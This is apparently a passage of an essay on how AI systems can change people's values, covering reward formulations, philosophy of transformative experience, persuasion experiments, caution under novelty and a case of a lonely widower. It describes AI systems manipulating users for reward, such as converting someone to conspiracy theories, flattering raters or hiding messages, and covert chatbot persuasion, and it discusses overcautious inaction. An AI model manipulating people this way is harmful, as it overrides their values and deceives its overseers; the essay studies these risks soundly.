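
In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now scores being shown them at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he would score being shown them at 100. Suppose each step is scored by the values Bob has at the time. Over ten steps, leaving him alone scores 100 in total. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 once and 100 nine times, for a total of 800, so the AI does best by converting him.

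Over only two steps, the AI would do better to leave Bob alone, by 20 to 0. But an AI that doesn't plan ahead isn't necessarily safe, because some kinds of influence are rewarded immediately. A recommender system that looks one step ahead will serve clickbait, because it gets a click now and loses the user's trust only later. A system that plans further ahead will avoid it. Changing how far ahead an AI plans therefore removes some incentives to influence people and creates others.

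### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts.

| Notion | Who judges | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self who exists at each step | The AI gains by turning people into selves who are easier to please |
| Final reward | The self who exists at the end | Earlier selves have no say, so the AI can do anything the last one will approve of |
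| Initial reward | The self who exists at the start | The AI may prevent people from ever changing their minds |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves who would have existed without the AI | The AI can't help people improve on how they would have developed anyway |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, but the AI may not alter how people's values develop | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
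| Myopic reward | The current self, one step at a time | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait, is still rewarded |
| Privileged reward | One self that the designers consider right | Somebody has to choose that self |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | If the selves disagree, the AI may have to do nothing |

Some common training methods resemble the riskier notions. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come close to real-time reward, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is closer to final reward. The chatbot can get a better rating by giving a better answer, but also by flattering the rater or hiding information.

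Initial reward seems safer, because an AI that ignores later values has no obvious reason to change them. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, it will keep him that way. Initial reward can even lead an AI to change a person's values. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he doesn't expect it to make him happy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, and he will come to hate being a poet. The AI will still encourage him to continue, because it serves only the values he started with.

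Proposals to judge actions by idealized values are a form of privileged reward. This approach works if the designers choose the reward well, but even a well-chosen reward can favour actions that turn the person into someone else, as Derek's example shows.

ParetoUD is short for Pareto-efficient and unambiguously desirable. The AI may adopt a plan only if every self the person could become considers it at least as good as the AI doing nothing. Among those plans, it picks one for which no alternative is better for one self without being worse for another. This prevents the AI from making any self worse off, but in Bob's case it permits only inaction.

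Carroll and colleagues found that all eight notions either encourage influence that people may not want or make an AI too cautious to be useful. Their small invented examples prove that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help friends whose values are changing, even without a theory of whose judgement counts.

### Two selves and four scores

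Suppose Ruth spends her evenings with friends, and her AI assistant could turn her into someone who would rather study chess. The table shows how each version of Ruth would score the two lives.

| | Friends, without the AI's influence | Chess, with the AI's influence |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth as she is now | 6 | 2 |
| Ruth after the change | 4 | 9 |

If present-day Ruth judges both lives, the assistant should leave her alone, since she gives the life with friends 6 and the chess life 2. If we judge each life by the self it produces, the assistant should change her. The life with friends leaves her as she is, so she gives it 6, while the chess life produces the changed Ruth, who gives it 9. If both selves have to agree, by default the assistant does nothing, because present-day Ruth prefers friends and the changed Ruth prefers chess.

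The last rule depends heavily on the default. If the assistant had already started changing people like Ruth, and a regulator needed both selves to agree before stopping it, the influence would continue. Carroll and colleagues take the default to be the AI doing nothing, but accept that "nothing" can be hard to define. A social media feed, for example, has to show posts in some order.

Comparing 9 with 6 also assumes that both selves use the same scale. Suppose the changed Ruth is more enthusiastic about everything, and we correct for this by halving her scores to 2 and 4.5. She still prefers chess by the same ratio, but judging each life by the self it produces now favours friends, by 6 to 4.5. We can't tell which scale is right from Ruth's choices, because she would choose chess on either one.

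Philosophers have discussed the same puzzle without AI. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* describes someone who expects that having a child would change their values. They could decide by the values they have now, or by those they will have when they are living with the result. Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher whose 2019 book is also called *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes giving past, present and future selves a say by taking a weighted average of their scores. If the changed Ruth has weight w and present-day Ruth has the rest, then

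chess = 2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w,

friends = 6(1 − w) + 4w = 6 − 2w.

Chess wins if w is more than 4/9, or about 44%. With equal weights it wins narrowly, by 5.5 to 5.

This is a reasonable way for Ruth to weigh her own future, since she can choose the weights and live with them. It works less well as an instruction to an AI that can decide which selves will exist. If the changed Ruth's opinion counts, the assistant can create a supporter of the change by changing her, much as the woman in the town could create voters by copying herself. It could also make that support stronger. If the assistant could create a Ruth who scored chess at 90, giving her opinion a weight of only 5% would be enough to outvote the present Ruth.

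### The same scores for teaching and manipulation

None of these calculations depends on how the assistant changes Ruth. Suppose it hides her friends' messages, lets her think they have lost interest, and praises her chess whenever she seems lonely. Now suppose instead that it teaches her chess by explaining famous games and finding her opponents at her level, and leaves her free to stop. She ends up loving chess in both cases, and the scores could be the same: 6, 2, 4 and 9. Any rule that uses only those four numbers would then permit both methods or forbid both.

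Carroll and colleagues make the same point by retelling Bob's story with Diana in his place. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer could nudge her to work out. While she is tired she doesn't want nudges, but once she has exercised she wants the AI to nudge her even on days when she will resist. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Many people would want an AI to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but any formula that uses only the scores must recommend the same action for both.

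If asked, present-day Ruth would probably score "learning chess from honest lessons" differently from "learning chess because my messages were hidden", so better scores might separate teaching from manipulation. Carroll and colleagues reply that it is very hard to collect everything that matters about a situation in advance. Their argument shows that designers can't rely on how satisfied people are with the results, which is most of what current systems learn from. It leaves open whether some set of scores could make the distinction.

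### How much the earlier self can know

Ruth has never been good at chess, so her score of 2 for a life of it may be a poor guess. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some guesses of this kind can't be improved beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, an experience can transform people by teaching them what something is like, which they couldn't have learned otherwise, and by changing their core preferences. Tasting an unfamiliar food usually does only the first. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a fruit that people reportedly either love or despise, so other people's reports can't tell you whether you will like it. Having a first child transforms people in both ways, so a person deciding whether to become a parent can't fully imagine that life and will judge it differently once they have it.

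If Paul is right, designers can't treat the earlier self as the better judge just because the AI hasn't influenced it yet. But other philosophers think people can know more in advance than Paul allows. Elizabeth Harman points out that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Paul answers that such a person may already have had the transformative experience. Amy Kind argues that the difference is one of degree, since someone with a good imagination can build on babysitting to imagine parenthood. Harman's and Kind's arguments are convincing for parenthood and chess, but less so for someone blind from birth who is offered sight.

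Paul's argument also can't justify an AI in overriding a refusal. A cult recruiter could make the same argument, telling people that they won't understand until they have joined. If the earlier self doesn't know what the change would be like, that is a reason to offer information, a conversation with people who have made the change, or a reversible trial, which for Ruth would take only a few lessons.

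### Legitimate value change

Nora Ammann, an AI alignment researcher, thinks we should ask how a change in values came about instead of whether the earlier or later self is right. *Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) opens the essay series *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* with the claim that human values are malleable. The series argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out simply freezing people's values as they are.

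Ammann compares two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he hears it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Unlike Elsa, Daniel directed the process and could have stopped or changed course at any point. Ammann suggests that this is much of what makes a change legitimate. In a third case, a recommendation algorithm feeds Finley videos about jazz until he is obsessed with it. Ammann considers that case unclear because nobody coerced Finley, but he hardly chose the obsession either.

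Daniel's case draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration. An aspirant works toward a value they only dimly grasp, and acts on what Callard calls *proleptic reasons*, which anticipate a fuller appreciation of that value. This explains how someone can rationally try to change their own values when their current values give them little reason to and they don't yet hold the new ones. If Ruth asks her assistant for chess lessons because she suspects there is something wonderful in the game, she is aspiring, and the assistant is helping with her own project.

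But the assistant could plant an inkling by showing Ruth a few films about brilliant chess players, waiting for her to wonder what she was missing, and then responding to her request. Someone may also join a cult because they dimly sense a deeper truth in it. Aspiration also doesn't cover every acceptable change, because many people come to love a child they didn't plan or a town they moved to for work.

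Ammann's test has a related weakness, which is that the freedom to stop protects people only if they still want to stop, and the AI may change that wish too. A reader of the essays imagined a pill that makes a gentle person 1% more murderous and comes with a million dollars. After the first pill, the second seems slightly less objectionable. The person can stop after any pill, and each decision is free and informed, but they may end up as someone they would have dreaded becoming. The reader also noted that people take on the values of every social group they join, mostly without choosing to, and that we rarely object. Ammann presents the account as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education, where adults shape children who are too young to direct the process.

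Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to turn such ideas into limits an engineer could apply. They accept that AI systems will influence what people want, and think ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in practice. Their AI may pursue a person's well-being only within five limits. It shouldn't set the person's short-term wants against their deeper values. The person should endorse the result at the end. The AI shouldn't shift the person's preferences too far or too fast compared with a baseline, such as what a human tutor would do. It shouldn't add to factual errors that affect what the person wants. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

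The limit on factual errors is the most useful for Ruth's case because it distinguishes the two methods, which her scores couldn't do. If the assistant hides her messages, she will falsely believe that her friends have lost interest in her, but honest lessons won't give her that belief. Requiring endorsement at the end doesn't help, since Ruth loves chess either way. A cap on the size or speed of change also treats good and bad influence alike, and could forbid an AI from helping someone give up heroin quickly. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparing with no intervention is the wrong standard for addiction. They don't specify the size of each limit, so whoever sets the numbers must still make the hardest decisions.

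### How far AI systems have shifted opinions

People's moral answers vary even when no AI is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, with six of the choices appearing twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer to the same choice between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was harder. Some participants began to consider fewer facts about the patients, while others seemed to vary at random. A single answer is therefore a poor record of what someone valued earlier, and researchers need a comparison group to distinguish AI influence from ordinary variation.

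The most realistic trial so far found that covert persuasion by a chatbot had little influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday use and gave people four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 American voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of these users had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds about the policy.

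Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion 0.034 standard deviations toward the chatbot's side. The single open conversation moved it 0.36, about ten times as much. The covert persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, an effect that could easily have been zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

Covert persuasion did so little partly because it rarely happened. Even after the researchers added prompts to encourage conversations about the economy, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw basic income mentioned. When the chatbot did raise it, it typically wrote about 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But lack of opportunity explains only part of the result, because the estimated effect on people who had received at least one covert argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations, and people whose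 habits gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up weren't persuaded any more than the others.

The effects of open persuasion fade, but they outlast a passing mood. In another experiment on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The praise made opinions more favourable by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that effect (0.101) remained three weeks later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested political conversations with British adults that averaged nine minutes. Between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at that rate, it would still be about 0.14 standard deviations after a month, four times the effect of eight weeks of covert arguments.

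AI can also influence behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured whether people donated a bonus payment or worked at a clicking task to raise money, and found that talking to an AI had sizable effects.

None of these trials measured whether people's deeper values changed. Someone who learns that a basic income would reduce poverty may start to support it because they always cared about poverty. The month-long trial of AI companions came closer, since it measured how much people grew to want an AI's company. We still don't know how much years of use might change someone's idea of friendship or fairness.

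The trials also tested chatbots that researchers had instructed to persuade people. Carroll and colleagues worry about systems that learn to change people without being instructed to, because doing so earns more reward in training. Velez and colleagues changed only their chatbot's instructions, and they note that training a model to persuade can make it more effective. Their users were more likely to say that the covert version seemed biased, and were somewhat less willing to keep using it. Training a system to keep its users would teach it to avoid influence that annoys them, but not influence they enjoy.

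### Getting both selves to agree on the method

Ruth's earlier and later selves disagree about chess, but they may agree about how an assistant is allowed to change her. Beforehand, she might say that she would accept lessons that could alter her tastes, but not an assistant that hid her messages. If she still says so after she has come to love chess, both selves approve of the lessons, and their agreement gives a verdict, which the four scores did not. Carroll and colleagues point out that their model can't directly represent preferences about how one's preferences should change.

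If the assistant hides her messages, the changed Ruth may not mind when she finds out. Her earlier objection should still count, because her indifference may be another result of the influence. Switching the assistant off for a month would provide some further evidence. If Ruth's love of chess disappears, it probably depended on constant encouragement. If it survives, the change was deep but not necessarily legitimate, since the effects of manipulation can also last.

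An earlier self's objection to a method deserves less weight when respecting it would harm other people. A council member might refuse to meet any of the copies because meeting them could arouse sympathy. If the AI system respected that refusal, it would shield the member's present values from honest evidence and deny 2,000 people their chance to be heard. Ruth can turn down chess lessons without giving a reason, but the council should have to hear true and relevant evidence about the people it governs, even though hearing it may change what its members value. To find out how much of any change came from the AI system, the council could have some members hear the same evidence directly from the copies and their neighbours, without the system's advice.

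## Acting when human judgement cannot be relied on

The town's council may need months to hear evidence about the copies, but the copies could ask the AI system for ballots tomorrow. The system could issue the ballots, refuse to, or ask the council what to do. It could also collect the copies' votes in a separate box and count them only if the council later approves, which would let the election go ahead in the meantime.

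In 2026 Stuart Armstrong proposed a research programme to teach AI systems to handle cases like this. A system would first learn to recognize when a situation is unlike those its values came from, and stop. Then it would learn to work out which values and concepts matter there, so it could ask a person a useful question. Eventually it would extend the values itself, with less and less help. Armstrong was looking for funding and leaned toward starting a company, so he has an interest in the idea's success. He accepts that the same skill would make AI systems, including dangerous ones, more capable in general.

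### Noticing novelty that matters

Almost every situation is new in some detail, and an assistant doing the shopping would never finish if it stopped at every unfamiliar product. It needs to notice only the new details that could change what people would want.

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, the Berkeley researcher Benjamin Plaut imagines a robot that learned to make coffee on a clear worktop and now finds a vase there. The robot's training is consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training, but they can't add everything, and some situations won't exist until after training. People also can't watch every action of every robot. Plaut therefore wants AI agents to recognize when they are uncertain, ask for help, and do something safe until it arrives.

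The same robot needn't ask about a mug in a new colour. The vase is different because "make coffee quickly" and "make coffee without damaging anything" used to require the same movements and now don't. An AI could look for such conflicts by keeping a list of goals that fit its past cases and stopping when they call for different actions. In the town, the two readings of "one person, one vote" give different answers as soon as a copy asks for a ballot. But this method will miss a conflict if the list omits the goal that people actually had.

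Detecting such conflicts automatically is hard even in CoinRun. In newer experiments, Plaut and colleagues let the agent hand over the rest of a level to a mentor who knew that the goal was the coin. Several sophisticated methods for detecting unusual inputs worked no better than asking for help at random. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than those methods were built to find. Two simple methods did better: in one, the agent asked for help when it was unsure of its next move, and in the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at every step. The fixed chance worked because an agent that had missed the coin wandered around until it happened to ask, so it would not help in situations where the first mistake kills someone.

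Language models carry some information about their own uncertainty. Plaut and colleagues tested 15 of them on multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model gave its answer helped to predict whether the answer was right. This was true even of chat models, whose probabilities don't match how often they are right. But those questions had agreed answers. A model might be highly confident that copies can't vote because every election it has read about fits that rule, and there is no agreed answer to check that against.

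Models can also act on uncertainty if someone tells them to. In another experiment, 12 models carried out 144 simulated tasks using tools such as web browsers. The researchers told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. With this instruction, average safety rose by 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03 on scales from 0 to 3. Another AI model gave the scores, and the instruction may have worked only by reminding the models to be careful. Still, the instruction takes almost no effort to add, and it helps with dangers that a model can already recognize.

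### Finding what the verdict should rest on

According to an old story, Plato defined a human as a featherless biped, and Diogenes answered by holding up a plucked chicken. Armstrong gave Anthropic's Claude a version that didn't mention a chicken, in which Diogenes gripped a small, pale fellow by the neck and argued that the fellow was too stupid to be human. Claude replied that the fellow was clearly human and suggested that Diogenes use a chicken instead.

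Someone objected that Plato's audience could see the chicken, whereas Claude had only Armstrong's words. That is a fair defence of Claude, but people who oversee an AI through its reports are in the same position. If the AI leaves out the feature that matters, they may confidently judge a case that differs from the real one.

One way to find the important features is to ask what a value is for. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, points out that he can predict that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in their bedroom, although he has never seen how they behave around scorpions. He infers it from their wish to stay healthy. He writes the value of an outcome *o* as

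V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x).

Here r(o) is what outcome o is worth for its own sake, and Impact(o, x) is the difference o makes to the expected value of another outcome x. If avoiding flu is worth 20 to someone and a vaccine cuts their risk from 30% to 10%, the vaccine is worth 0.2 × 20 = 4 to them, minus the discomfort of the injection.

The same reasoning lets an AI predict that people would hate a catastrophe that has never happened, because it would destroy so much else they value. It helps less when r(o) itself is in doubt, as when someone asks whether a second, identical stream of experience is worth anything. People's beliefs can also be false. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke who wants to only because they think smoking is harmless.

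### How well models extend values

Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to practise family medicine. An AI assistant that understands why the patient chose them will recommend a specialist who explains things well, while one that wrongly infers that the patient prefers family medicine will recommend any family doctor.

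*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models predict a user's choices from the user's values or from stylistic preferences that accompany them. A model read up to 40 choices by one user, who might always prefer an AI agent that avoided harm and wrote formally to one that promoted justice and wrote informally. The model then predicted whether the user would choose a formal agent that promoted justice or an informal one that avoided harm. Across nine models, the predictions followed the user's values only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised this to 33%, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones, and extra examples made no difference.

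The examples didn't show whether the user cared about harm or formality, so a model that chose formality was still consistent with them. Most people would probably assume that avoiding harm mattered more, but the test doesn't show this. In one check, people predicted the choice that fitted the user's value 91% of the time, but the researchers had already told them what the user valued. Models also did well with that information. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may score differently. If the bias persists, it will do the most harm in assistants that learn from people's choices without asking the reasons for them.

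Training a model on one value can also change how it acts on others. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. They trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, then measured how far each copy moved toward or away from the other values. A model that went from acting on a value in 60% of test conflicts to 80% scored 0.5, because it had closed half the gap to 100%.

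Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the patterns inside the model when it acted on the values predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.45, though the best possible for this kind of method was about 0.89. Developers therefore can't tell from reading a list of values how a model trained on it will behave.

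Liu and colleagues also trained a model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that went against those values into the conversation. Sets whose values had similar internal patterns held up better (a correlation of 0.43). A developer could make a set more coherent by dropping the value that clashes with the others, but that value might be the one users most need. The study also measured only how values move together in models, and did not test whether people would extend them in the same way.

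In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) propose a way to handle tasks too complex for people to judge. A powerful AI would split each task into parts simple enough for a human-level AI to solve and judge, then combine the results. Developers would regularly update the human-level AI as people's values changed. The plan relies on the hypothesis that if every part is acceptable, the combined result will be too.

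Mai and colleagues give an example where this fails. An AI has to book a restaurant for a group of friends by asking each person what they like, finding a restaurant they all like, and booking a table. Each step is harmless on its own, but if the AI books every restaurant that anyone mentions before looking for one they all like, a dozen restaurants may hold tables that nobody will use. They suggest limiting how an AI can combine steps and having the human-level AI judge a summary of the whole plan. They haven't tested the hypothesis, and it seems least likely to hold for harms that build up gradually.

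### What waiting is worth

Suppose an action has a 90% chance of gaining 10 and a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100. Acting now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

Now suppose that waiting costs 2 and reveals every bad case in time. The AI then acts only in the good cases, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7.

If waiting reveals only half of the bad cases, the AI will still cause the loss 5% of the time, and waiting is worth

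0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 − 2 = 2.

Never acting is worth 0, so waiting is worthwhile if it reveals more than 30% of the bad cases, but not if nobody learns anything from the extra time.

Sometimes a small trial is better than waiting. If the AI can first act at a tenth of the scale, and this reveals every bad case, it loses 10 in a bad case instead of 100. If nothing else is lost, the trial is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. But some harms don't appear in small trials. Letting one person copy herself once would not reveal what happens to an election when she makes 2,000 copies.

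These results depend on the loss being permanent. If someone could repair the damage for 20, acting at once would be worth 9 − 2 = 7, the same as waiting for perfect information. Plaut prefers the word "irreparable" to "irreversible" because people can make up for some mistakes that they can't undo. If the coffee robot breaks an ordinary vase, its owner can buy another, but they can't replace one that was the last thing their mother made.

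People's estimates of unfamiliar risks are also rough. If the chance of loss were 9% instead of 10%, acting now would be worth 0.1 instead of −1, and an AI that compared only acting with not acting would choose to act. Waiting for perfect information would be worth about 7 either way, so the case for waiting doesn't require such precise estimates.

An agent can't always learn from experience which actions are safe. In a problem that Plaut calls "Heaven or Hell", one of two actions leads to a high reward forever and the other to none forever, and the agent learns which is which only after choosing. Plaut and colleagues proved that an agent with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor in the long run, even when some mistakes are irreparable, while asking for help less and less often. They also proved a result for agents that have no mentor and instead start with situations close to those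 they know, move outward gradually, and do nothing in the most unfamiliar ones.

Both proofs assume that similar situations call for similar actions. This assumption is often the weak point for values. A program that feels pain might differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of code, and an AI that compared the code would judge them nearly identical. Plaut replies that similarity should refer to whatever features affect the result. But then an AI would need to know which features affect a moral verdict before it could tell how unfamiliar a situation was.

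### When caution or questions do harm

Waiting has downsides too, as in Wei Dai's example of the game with sentient creatures. If waiting caused a loss of 8 instead of 2 in the earlier example, it would be worth only 1 with perfect information and −4 if it revealed half of the bad cases. Doing nothing isn't always worth 0 either. If a patient will probably die without treatment, even a risky treatment may be better than none.

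Questions can also change the person who answers them. Discussing *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai warned that an AI might not know how to ask for help without the risk of corrupting the person it asked. An AI that was too cautious might do nothing, or make many poor decisions because they seemed safe, while one that wasn't cautious enough might corrupt people despite trying hard not to.

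For example, an AI might ask a widower whether he would like a treatment that stopped him missing his wife. He would learn from the question that his grief is optional, and he couldn't unlearn it. The wording of a question can influence people too, much as Armstrong's description misled Claude. An AI can reduce this risk by showing people the original evidence along with its summary, describing the case differently to different people, and asking them before they become attached to one answer. But none of this helps if merely learning about an option changes what someone wants.

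It also matters whom the AI asks. Rohin Shah hoped that highly trained supervisors could teach AI systems to consider whether people were ready for a new technology before providing it. Dai thought giving a few people so much power carried a high risk of corrupting them. Paul Christiano pointed out that supervisors can help train an AI to be useful but can't take the place of the user it is trying to help. An expert on grief can explain what usually happens to widowers who take the treatment, but can't decide for a particular widower whether he would rather keep missing his wife.

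### A parliament of AI systems

The moral parliament that Dale and Saad favour would be a group of AI systems with different moral outlooks. It would act only if most or all of its members voted to, and no member could act on its own. An argument that misleads one member will probably not mislead all the others, so a bad argument should usually result in inaction, which people can correct later.

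As a simple test, Dale and Saad suggest convening a parliament of three copies of the language model GPT-4, one trained to respond as a utilitarian, one as a believer in moral rules and one as a defender of common sense. Researchers would show them invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad evolved for reasons unconnected to moral truth. The members would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person is fictional. The parliament would pass if at least one member voted no.

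The members need to make different mistakes. If each of three members has an independent 10% chance of approving something terrible, all three will approve it only once in a thousand. But if they share the same blind spot, the chance that all three approve it is still 10%. Copies of one model probably share many blind spots, even if they have learned to argue for different philosophies. Models from different companies may share them too. On the Deep Value Benchmark, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that pairs of models gave the same answer 74% of the time, compared with about 58% if their answers were unrelated.

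A parliament can also be too cautious. If ten members each have an independent 90% chance of approving a good action, they will approve it unanimously only 35% of the time. Letting them debate might help them agree, and would make their reasons easier for people to follow, but Dale and Saad note that it could also lead to groupthink or secret deals. They accept that the approach loses much of its appeal where inaction is dangerous, as when a car is moving along a motorway. Nobody yet knows whether the approach would work for threats to an AI's values other than evolutionary arguments.

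Even a unanimous preference may not settle what a parliament should do. Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that the weight of a moral view should depend on the circumstances. Judging actions by their consequences, for instance, makes sense only if someone can predict the consequences. Suppose that such a view scores plan A at 9 and plan B at 8, while a view based on duties scores them at 3 and 2. Both views prefer A. But if A's results are hard to predict, the first view might get only 20% of the weight for A and 80% for B. The totals are then

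A = 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2,

B = 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.8.

Plan B wins although Plan A ranks higher under both views. Szabo and Modgil regard such reversals as a limit of voting methods that ignore context. In this example, though, the reversal happens only because scores under the duty-based view are all low, so the reversal also depends on treating the two scales as comparable.

### A lonely man asks for company

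Suppose Martin, a 74-year-old widower, asks his AI assistant to provide most of his company. He wants to talk to it every evening and is tired of making an effort with other people.

The assistant first has to decide whether Martin's request is new in a way that matters. Lonely people have long talked to pets and listened to the radio, so an evening's chat needs no special caution. The word "most" makes this request different, because Martin is asking for conversation without the people who might also help him in a crisis. Giving him pleasant evenings and making sure he has people around him may once have required the same actions, but the two goals may now conflict.

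Next, the assistant should find out why he values company. He may enjoy talking, want someone to notice if he falls ill, or miss being useful to others. Suppose the evening chats are worth 6 to him for their own sake, and having someone who would help in an emergency is worth 100. If the chats lead him to neglect his neighbours, and his chance of having such help falls from 60% to 50%, the chats' total value is 6 − 10 = −4. If the assistant helps him stay in touch with his neighbours and the chance rises to 65%, the total is 6 + 5 = 11. If he is housebound and nobody visits, he may have no friendships to lose, in which case the chats are worth the full 6.

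The assistant doesn't know these numbers, so it has to ask. It should ask plainly, and not at the end of a warm conversation when he doesn't want it to leave. It could tell him what the month-long trial of AI companions found, including that people were no less lonely at the end, and how limited the trial was. Then it could ask what he would want it to do if he stopped answering his neighbours' calls. His answer will be useful later, when he may no longer care about the calls.

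Refusing Martin's request until there is better evidence would leave him alone every evening, perhaps for years. A moral parliament that required unanimity might do that. A member who cared most about Martin's freedom would vote to grant his request, but a member who cared most about his health might vote against it, and the parliament would then do nothing.

A limited trial is better. Martin and the assistant could agree on a month of evening conversations, with one evening a week kept free for other people. They would first write down how many people he sees, how he sleeps, and who would drive him to hospital. Martin can reverse the trial only while his friends are still willing to hear from him, so the assistant should raise the subject as soon as he starts turning down invitations.

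The assistant should also review the month as a whole. It may have been right to comfort Martin each time they talked and still have left him with no reason to go out, much as the restaurant assistant took only harmless steps. Developers who train an assistant to be warm have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues cite research in which such training made models more likely to agree with users and to make mistakes, so a warmer assistant might be more likely to agree with Martin that the pain in his chest isn't serious.

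If he is seeing fewer people after a month but says he is happier than he has been in years, the assistant should show him what they wrote down and suggest a week without the chats. If he still wants to continue, it should let him, because it is his life and nobody knows that he is wrong. It should keep passing on his neighbours' messages and never suggest that it needs him.

The company that makes the assistant faces a different decision, because millions of people may ask for the same thing. It could offer the service in some places a year before others, then compare how many friends people have in the two groups of places. If people with the service lose friends who would have helped them, the company should change the service, even if most users say they are happy.
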